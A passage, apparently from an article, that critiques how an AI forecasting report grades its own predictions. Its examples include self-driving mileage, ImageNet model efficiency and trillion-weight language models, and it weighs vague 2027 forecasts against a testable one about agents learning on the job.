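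The people who run it still choose the questions and grade their own forecasts. They marked as correct a forecast that no self-driving car company would cover more than 15 million miles in 2019, when Waymo, the leader, covered 1.45 million. They also marked as correct a forecast that a small network would match the best accuracy on ImageNet with a tenth as many weights, although the network they cite was slightly less accurate and had about a fifth as many. A third forecast, of the first language model with 10 trillion weights, was marked correct because Microsoft had demonstrated software that could train models of up to 32 trillion. If the last two were marked wrong, the strict success rate would fall to 45 per cent.

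In 2018 the report forecast that deep learning would continue to dominate the discussion without major alternatives. A year later it counted this as a partial hit, commenting that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". Some of its forecasts for 2027 are also hard to evaluate. One reads, in full, "AGI 2027" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). A much more useful one predicts that an AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to its model. If it comes true, an agent will have learned on the job. Sutton and Patel considered the inability to do this a major weakness of language models in 2025.
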